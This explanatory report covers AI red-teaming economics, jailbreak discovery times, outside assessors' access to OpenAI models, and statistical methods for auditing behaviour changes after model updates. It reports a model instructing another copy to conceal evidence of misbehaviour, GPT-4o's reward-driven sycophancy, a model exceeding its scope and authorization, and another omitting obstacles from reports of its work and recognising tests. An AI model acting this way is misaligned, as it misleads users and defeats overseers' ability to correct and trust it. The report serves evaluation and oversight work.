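Contractors earn the same whether or not they find anything, while a contest pays only for success, so it can attract many more people for the same money. Nasr and colleagues' contest drew more than 500 participants, and its prizes totaled about as much as the seven experts cost.

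Most of that effort goes unpaid. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a set of safeguards against chemical-weapons questions. It paid $55,000 to four winners and estimated that the 339 participants had spent 3,700 hours in total. The prizes averaged about $15 for each hour spent, but the other participants received nothing.

The largest standing contest is the Arena, run by the security company Gray Swan. About 15,000 people use it, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. One user, a security engineer at a games company who started for fun, earned $10,000 in nearly a year from more than 1,000 challenges, or less than $10 each. A developer can't count on that enthusiasm for dull but important tests, such as checking hundreds of drug doses.

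UK AISI says that a contest it ran with Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025), which analyses the contest, describes these as successful attacks, out of 1.8 million submitted. Thousands of them may exploit the same weakness, so the number of separate faults to repair is probably much smaller than 62,000.

Employees can start testing a model before it is ready for outsiders, and they know its design. But they also know what results their employer wants, which may bias their findings. Their salaries are a fixed cost, which makes them better suited to continuous testing than to a single large exercise.

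With a trained attacker, most of the cost is computing. One of the automated methods in the Pictionary study trained a small language model on 200 attempts per scenario. For 75 scenarios, that would be 15,000 attempts against each target. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a customer-service conversation with GPT-5.4 mini at about four cents. If each attempt cost the same, the total would be about $630, plus the computing for the attacker. At the other extreme, GPT-Red used about as much computing as OpenAI's recent reinforcement learning of production models.

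One method can also supply training data for another. Gray Swan uses attacks from its contests to train Shade, an automated attacker that it sells to companies, so the prize money spent on a contest helps produce new tests after the contest ends.

### Hours to break a safeguard

UK AISI's red team has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Every model would therefore fail a pass-or-fail test, but the time an expert needs to get past the safeguards can still show improvement. According to the UK government, the time to find a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. UK AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request.

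The most recent figure is from May 2026, when The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Longer attack times are progress because they make misuse more expensive. At the contractors' rate of $139 an hour, ten minutes of expert work costs $23 and six hours costs about $830. People without the skill or patience give up, and the developer has more time to notice the attempts and close the attacker's account.

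But the improvement is uneven across subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Developers have put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects. A single figure for "hours to break" could therefore be wrong by a factor of 30 for some requests.

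The time an expert takes to break a model also depends on luck. Suppose the expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work, and two models are equally hard to break. Breaking the second model once would still take at least twice as long as breaking the first a third of the time, and at least 40 times as long only once in 41 tries. So a 40-fold rise is probably real even if it comes from one break of each model, while a doubling means little without repeated attempts by several people.

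Expert hours measure how long it takes to discover an attack, which is much longer than it takes to copy one. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the next user needs only minutes. Automation can also reduce the effort of discovery. UK AISI announced in February 2026 that an automated technique could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers should therefore report compute and the number of queries alongside expert hours.

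### The strain on testers

Testing for abuse, suicide or violent extremism means reading material that can be upsetting. Content moderators have the same problem, but red-teamers also have to write as the abuser would, sometimes for hours, and keep trying until an attack works. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse and colleagues, 2025) argues that this role-playing can cause harm of its own. It recommends borrowing protections from actors, therapists and conflict photographers, who also have to separate themselves from distressing work.

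Testers should know what the subject is before they agree to work on it, be able to refuse a topic without losing pay, and have access to counselling that doesn't report to their manager. At eight hours a day, 144 hours of testing takes one person 18 working days, but a limit of four hours a day on disturbing material doubles that to 36. A developer that leaves the extra days out of the schedule will be tempted to drop the limit when a release date approaches.

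Automation can reduce people's exposure to harmful material by repeating known attacks and sorting the responses, though someone still has to read a sample. Contests are harder to make safe because the organiser may never meet the participants, and those who win nothing see the same material without pay.

### What access changes

A tester's hours are worth more with better access, because each level answers a different question:

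| What the tester can use | What it can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product | Whether an attack gets past all the safeguards together | Which safeguard failed, or nearly failed |
| The model without filters | How the policy behaves by itself | Why it learned to behave that way |
| The reward model's scores | Which bad responses training would reinforce | Whether the policy has learned them |
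| Training checkpoints, data and logs | When a behaviour appeared, and what the model was training on | Anything the developer did not record or share |

OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) since GPT-4. CAISI's testers also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI says this helped them understand the system's architecture before they attacked the released version.

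Testing a finished model cannot answer some questions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by a model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it might become more worried if the next model showed far fewer such incidents, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A test would find no problems whether the model had stopped misbehaving or had learned to hide it. An investigator with checkpoints and training logs could at least look for the point where the behaviour disappeared, and check whether training had discouraged the misbehaviour or only its visible signs.

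Time also limits access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long outside testers had before several releases. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5, and UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch. A week is ample for a jailbreak that takes six hours to find, but short for reading training records.

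More data helps only if evaluators have time to read it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

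### OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
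|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Publishes two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential details |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
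| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Assessors' access goes well beyond what ordinary pre-release testing involves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff. The list does not name reward models, although the code and data could include them. One claim Apollo will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. Reward scores for subversive and honest responses to the same prompt would be direct evidence on this.

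Critics say the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and that three former OpenAI safety researchers consider the terms a retreat.

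These limits matter more when an assessor finds no faults, because the assessor can vouch only for the records OpenAI chose to share. A serious fault found in those records is still a valid finding.

OpenAI has reasons for some restrictions, because assessors will see unreleased models and trade secrets, and a leak could help attackers as well as competitors. The agreement with Apollo also partly protects against selective disclosure. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing anything it learned only from a conversation with an employee, but if OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency"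 and describes it as essential to the pilot.

Assessors' right to publish is of little use if publication can be delayed indefinitely. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors make them public. A delay is sensible when the finding is a working attack. Software security researchers usually set a deadline in such cases, often 90 days, and then publish whether or not the company has fixed the fault. There is less reason to delay a finding that a model deceives its users, because it gives attackers much less to exploit.

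Commercial ties can compromise independence as well. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers resembles ordinary contracting, as thezvi points out. OpenAI was Gray Swan's first customer, and Forbes reports that a Gray Swan founder chairs the committee of OpenAI's foundation board that oversees the safety of major launches. Readers need to know about such ties, even though they do not make a result wrong.

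### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. This category covers the most capable models, and by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Annex XI requires the technical documentation for these models to describe any internal or external adversarial testing.

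The Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. Developers can show that they comply with it by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which is voluntary. The code's safety chapter asks signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. It allows exceptions when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

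A developer can therefore meet the Act's requirement with its own staff, as long as it documents the work. Neither text specifies how many hours or attempts of testing are sufficient.

### When to stop

If a model produces no failures in n independent trials, statistics can limit how high its true failure rate p might be. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

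p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

If a model passes all 1,000 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, so it could still fail 3,000 times in a million uses. To lower that limit to one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

Even that limit assumes the judge notices every failure. If the judge misses a fifth of failures, the limit for 1,000 trials rises to about 0.37%. If the judge misses every failure of some kind, the trials provide no evidence about that kind. Running ten prompts a hundred times each also provides much weaker evidence than running a thousand different prompts, because it covers only ten situations.

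The bound applies to prompts drawn at random from the same source as the test prompts, but an attacker chooses prompts because they work. If one prompt in a million gets a model to reveal dangerous information, a thousand random trials would miss all such prompts 99.9% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal might still find one in an afternoon and then use it repeatedly. In a real example, deliberately chosen gibberish fooled a leading reward model, although random tokens never did.

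Deciding when to stop an adversarial search therefore needs another measure, such as how often the search still finds something new. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next success will reveal a new failure mode at

(number of failure modes seen exactly once) / (total number of successes)

If 20 of the failure modes found in the Pictionary study's 386 successes had each appeared only once, the chance that the next success would reveal a new one would be 20/386, or about 5%. At $52 a success, finding the next new failure mode would cost about $1,000. That would be a low price for a failure that might involve stolen money, but a high one for a failure that only involved rude replies.

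The estimate applies only while the same kind of tester keeps searching in the same way. For GPT-5.4 mini, the experts' attacks broke 47.6% of scenarios, and adding the automated attacks raised this to 83.3%. Even if the experts had stopped finding new weaknesses, many would still have remained. Before stopping, a developer should try a different kind of tester or level of access, and continue if that produces new failures.

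Developers can also forecast failures in ordinary use that are too rare to appear in a test. A prompt that produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) estimates that chance, p, for each test prompt. When the failure is a particular piece of text, developers can calculate p from the model's token probabilities instead of drawing millions of samples. The researchers found that the highest p in a set of prompts tends to rise predictably as the set grows, with −log(−log p) increasing roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

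Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The negative natural logarithm of that probability has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about 3% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 18% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have shown no failures.

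The researchers' forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. Such forecasts give a developer some warning before a product reaches millions of people, and a reason to delay a release even after a test finds no failures. But they rely on future users sending the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set, so they cannot predict what a determined attacker will find.

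## Auditing behaviour after a model update

Test results describe one version of a model, but developers keep changing their models. A behaviour audit compares a model before and after a change to find unintended differences. OpenAI ran many checks on an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but still missed a change that users noticed within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see the new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began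 restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

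Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose a candid answer scored 0.4 points higher than a flattering one under the old reward, and each of three changes raised the flattering answer's score by 0.15. The candid answer would still lead by 0.25 after any one change, but after all three the flattering answer would lead by 0.05, and training would begin to favour it. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this, so an audit has to test the model with all of them combined.

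OpenAI did test the combined model, but each check had a gap:

| Check | What it covered | Why it could miss sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | None of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as those about suicide or health | A user who wants reassurance is not an attacker |
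| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | People may like a response that flatters them |
| Free use by internal experts | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's written principles | Testers noticed a change in tone and style, but did not name sycophancy |

The user trial was also weak because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward. If a policy has learned to earn approval by flattering users, their ratings will make it look better. To detect reward hacking, a developer needs evidence that was not used to create the reward.

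OpenAI had to weigh the experts' unease against good test results and satisfied trial users. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trial looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some volunteers try new versions earlier, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be slight.

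OpenAI published this account of its own update a week after the release and calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment. The account describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time to see which ones mattered. It also omits test scores, the number of experts who objected, and how often experts had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. The case shows that expert impressions can be right, but readers cannot judge how reliable they are without that last figure.

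### An audit step by step

A developer who wants to catch such a change before release can work through six steps:

1. List everything that changed, including parts outside the model such as the system prompt, safety filters and tools, and write down the expected effects.
2. Run a regression set, a fixed set of prompts, on both versions with the same settings.
3. Run fresh prompts on both versions.
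4. Let experts use both versions freely, preferably without knowing which is which.
5. Read the responses to every prompt whose outcome changed.
6. Decide whether to release, using a rule written before the results came in.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, recommends combining the second and third steps. A fixed set of prompts makes results comparable across many versions, but developers repair the failures it exposes, so it gradually becomes a list of problems they have already solved. Fresh prompts can reveal new failures.

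For the fifth step, the auditor first sorts each response into an outcome, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or approving an action. Abbas and colleagues define drift as the share of prompts on which the two versions produce different outcomes:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a prompt and g is the outcome a version produces.

Drift can show changes in behaviour that don't affect the average. Suppose the old and new versions each refuse 100 of the same 1,000 prompts, but only 60 prompts are refused by both. The refusal rate is 10% for both versions, but 80 outcomes have changed, so drift is 8%. The new version answers 40 prompts that the old one refused, and a specialist may find that some of those answers are dangerous.

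Some changes after an update are improvements and others are deliberate, so drift is not a failure rate. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's November 2026 model writes more briefly by default than earlier ones, and that OpenAI told developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise". Shorter answers from that model are expected, but an app that kept the old instruction might now produce answers too short to be useful. Companies that build on a model therefore need to repeat the audit with their own prompts.

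The drift statistic can miss a change in what a model says. If a user announces a plan to quit a job in anger, one version may urge caution and the next may applaud. Both versions answered, so the outcome is the same and the prompt adds nothing to drift. The GPT-4o update could have scored close to zero on this measure. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring content as well. For sycophancy, raters could judge whether each response corrects a user's false claim or points out the risks of a plan.

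### How much disagreement is normal

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. An auditor needs to measure this variation before attributing a difference to an update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did so when they compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that they found self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for repeated runs of the same version.

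Suppose, as an invented case, that a version disagrees with itself on 7% of 1,000 prompts, and that the old and new versions disagree on 10% of a separate 1,000. To judge whether the gap could be chance, divide it by its standard error:

z = (0.10 − 0.07) / √(0.085 × 0.915 × 2/1,000) ≈ 2.4

The 0.085 is the average of the two rates. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear less than 2% of the time. With only 300 prompts in each sample, the same percentages give a z of about 1.3, and a gap at least this large would appear by chance almost one time in five. An auditor who uses the same prompts in both samples needs a different test that pairs the results by prompt, which usually makes smaller changes detectable.

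Even with a baseline, drift is a poor detector of small shifts spread over many prompts. Take a prompt that a model either answers or refuses, and let a and b be the old and new versions' chances of refusing it. The two versions disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of their self-disagreement rates, a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), leaves exactly

(a − b)²

If the chance of refusal rises from zero to 10% on every prompt, drift exceeds this baseline by only one percentage point, but the overall refusal rate rises by ten points, which is easy to notice. Auditors should therefore track both figures, since drift reveals opposite changes that cancel out in the overall rate, and the overall rate reveals small changes in the same direction across prompts.

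### How small a change a test can detect

A report of "no change" means little unless it includes how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan built a test around this idea in October 2026. It measures a model's disposition (its stable tendencies), such as whether it declines resources or powers that its task does not require. Each of the two main sets has 180 prompts, made by wording 30 questions six ways. A third set has 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies the replies.

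To check the test's reliability, Kaplan ran every version twice and compared the two sets of replies. On the self-interest questions, the two runs typically differed by about three percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, as expected from chance alone.

The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time varied widely. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, when the model could reason before answering. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so the test might well miss a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

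The main way to detect smaller changes is to ask more questions, but halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many. Using a better judge would help much less, because the classifier accounted for only 2–16% of the variability and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' replies. A judge's consistent errors also tend to cancel when the same judge scores both versions, unless the change is of a kind the judge cannot recognise. A judge that overlooked flattery, for example, would have found little difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

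Kaplan then created drift on purpose by fine-tuning models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, some of them subtly harmful. The table compares each version of Qwen with one fine-tuned only on correct answers:

| Harmful share of training answers | Change in aligned self-interest answers, reasoning on | Same, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Same, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
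| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points worse. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an audit should cover both settings. A developer that audits only the default setting could approve a model that behaves badly for some customers.

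The study also shows why auditors should report each behaviour separately. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, two clearly shifted but the overall score did not change. Some shifts among seven behaviours could be chance, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the two that had shifted. Self-interest scores fell by about 18 points in the first run and by 12 points on the new questions. Effects that stand out among many often shrink when researchers test them again.

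Kaplan's results show that a behaviour test can miss a large change because of one setting. They do not establish how often ordinary product updates cause such drift, since the models are small and the harmful training was deliberate.

### Looking for changes nobody listed

Auditors can find candidate behaviours for the regression set with Diff Mining, which compares the logits of two model versions. Kocher and colleagues, who developed the method, suggest using the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts and counting the tokens with the 100 largest logit increases at each position.

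The choice of text affects what the method finds. In the model from the 2025 auditing game, it found words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, which matched planted beliefs about recipes and code. Spanish and multilingual text also produced colour words, which matched a planted belief about responses in Spanish. A collection of maths problems revealed a planted belief about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor should therefore choose text that covers the languages and subjects that the product's customers use.

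Product updates often combine several changes, as the GPT-4o update did, and a single list of words would mix them. Kocher and colleagues also tried a statistical method that groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts. On the model trained on false facts about baking and Python, it sorted the baking and coding words into largely separate groups. A third group was almost entirely all-caps fragments from headings in the training documents. The groups can help an auditor separate changes, but some will reflect harmless quirks of the training data.

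Logit diff amplification (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) amplifies the difference between two versions' logits as the new version generates text, so that rare new behaviours become common enough to see. For example, if an update raises the log-odds of a harmful reply from −7 to −6, the reply's probability rises from 0.09% to only 0.25%. Adding that difference five more times brings the log-odds to −1 and the probability to 27%. Too much amplification makes the text incoherent, so an auditor has to adjust the strength. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it only reads logits on existing text.

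Trait monitoring measures a model's activations instead of its behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues (2026) find directions in the activations associated with particular traits and measure how far fine-tuning moves the model along them. When Kaplan applied their code to Qwen, these measurements changed steadily as the harmful share of the training data grew, even while the answers written after reasoning stayed the same. The method is therefore a useful check on a behaviour test, though it requires access to activations and covers only the traits the auditor has chosen.

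None of these tools can determine whether a change is bad, and researchers developed them largely on models with deliberately planted or induced changes. An update may change a chatbot's tone without introducing distinctive vocabulary, and expert testing remains one of the few ways to notice that.

### Tests built from real use

Invented prompts may also differ from what people ask in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests on cases that users had flagged for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). It also reports a forecast of misaligned behaviour from a simulated deployment, which was based on internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Such tests can include situations that the writers of a regression set would not have imagined.

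Cases that users flagged can make a new version look better than it is. Suppose the old version has a random 20% chance of answering any question wrongly. Users flagged wrong answers, but if the old version answered the same questions again, it would be wrong only about 20% of the time. A new version with the same error rate would seem to have fixed about four-fifths of the failures. Auditors can avoid this mistake by comparing the new version's answers to the flagged questions with fresh answers from the old version.

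Flagged cases also leave out failures that users enjoy or don't notice, such as flattery and convincing errors. Experts can catch some of these by reading a random sample of conversations. Long conversations are harder to replay because the user's later messages were replies to the old version. If the new version's first response differs, the user's recorded second message may no longer make sense, in which case a simulated user has to take over.

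### Changes behind an unchanged name

Outside auditors may not know that a model has changed. Most reach it through an API, an interface for sending requests from software, using a model name that the provider controls. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title to mean undisclosed changes that materially affect what users experience. The cause may be new model weights, a different system prompt, a new safety filter or a rule that sends some requests to another model.

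Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, and seven published numerical safety results. But none gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one described in those results. In its GPT-5 report, for example, OpenAI gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without stating which dated API versions these names refer to. Anthropic came closest by naming the fixed version it tested, but outsiders cannot confirm that they receive that version. One researcher scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

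Even an openly announced change can make audit results ambiguous. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in 19 months, so a test result filed under that name alone could refer to any of them. The hosting company Replicate avoids this ambiguity by labelling each version with a code computed from its contents, which lets an auditor check later that a version is identical to the one tested.

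A model's contract terms can also obstruct auditing. Six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking explicitly or forbid competitive uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking done in good faith. They also propose that providers fully re-evaluate a model after a large change in capability or refusals, update its documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and publish a log entry after any change to a component such as a filter or system prompt. They offer their thresholds only as examples, and acknowledge that providers could tune a model to pass the chosen prompts while its behaviour changes on others.

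A model's behaviour can change substantially while its API name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. According to Kaplan's summary, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can redirect that name to an updated model, which plausibly explains the change, but outsiders cannot confirm that this happened. Kaplan adds that neither this study nor similar ones report the smallest change they could reliably measure.

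*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) argues that audits of hosted models expire. Facchini asked models from five providers to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Within each study, the founder's name and university varied while the pitch stayed the same. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

A year after the 2025 tests, the providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the service that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the extra investment it gave them had shrunk by about a fifth. The retired models' successors showed the same preference to different degrees, and one funded these founders more often instead of giving them more money.

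The first audit was therefore still a fair guide to the direction of the bias, but not to its size or form. This matters for rules such as New York City's, under which a bias audit of a hiring tool can be used as evidence for up to a year. The providers promised zero to six months' notice of changes, but gave less than they promised in both cases Facchini could check.

Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and having providers attach a version record to every response. Until they do, a company that relies on a hosted model can run a small regression set at regular intervals and keep the dated responses. A sudden shift in those responses, larger than the model's usual disagreement with itself, would be a reason to repeat the full audit. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has an easier task, because it decides when the model changes.

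### When the numbers and the experts disagree

The GPT-4o update left OpenAI with good numbers and uneasy experts, and no agreed way to weigh them. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how a developer could do it. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious fault, and experts feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. When they are uneasy, the chance of a fault is

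0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

If releasing a faulty update does five times as much harm as delaying a release, and the delay is long enough to find and fix the fault, the developer should wait whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. Here the chance is 25%, so the developer should wait, even though the experts' unease will be a false alarm three times out of four. Good user ratings would lower that chance only if faulty updates tended to get worse ratings than sound ones, but a flattering model may well get better ratings.

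A developer can use the delay to test an impression. The uneasy experts pick out the conversations that bothered them and describe what the responses have in common. Someone then writes new prompts of that kind and runs them on both versions. Raters who do not know which version wrote each response check for the pattern. If the versions differ, the developer has a measurement of the difference and can add the prompts to the regression set. If they do not, the experts may have been wrong, or the prompts may have missed what the experts noticed. The release rule should state in advance who decides in that case.

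In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, because of the model's behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. The decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. It is a weaker test of the promise to act on impressions when the measurements look good, because OpenAI has not said that the two conflicted in this case.

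On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose main findings thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the previous public version. The new model performed about as well on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI also found that it was less resistant to jailbreaks, and changed which high-risk requests the model refuses.

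GPT-6.1 had fallen short in two areas, one of which was honest reporting to the user. GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1, since the comparison is with GPT-6. But users who upgraded from the last public version received a model that was worse in this respect, and OpenAI evidently judged the decline acceptable. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests, so equal scores on the alignment tests are weaker evidence that it behaves the same in real use. thezvi goes further and argues that similar scores probably mean OpenAI is losing ground.

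The day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for employees' use of a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. OpenAI now also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepts that this will slow releases. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company cites the GPT-6.1 delay as an example of taking more time to meet its safety criteria.

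A safety case could change how a developer treats an expert's unease. In 2025, the experts' impressions had to outweigh favourable results before OpenAI would stop a release. If the developer must instead argue that the model is safe, an unexplained impression is a gap in the argument that somebody has to investigate. How much this changes depends on how strictly the people approving the safety case examine it.

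For the most severe risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision to the company's leadership. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership may accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Leaders are also accountable for what a delay costs the company, so they have a reason to favour release when the evidence is unclear. A developer can make leaders' decisions easier to check by recording every expert objection before release, the reason for overruling any of them, and what users later experienced. After enough updates, the developer could use those records to replace the invented 60% and 20% with real figures.
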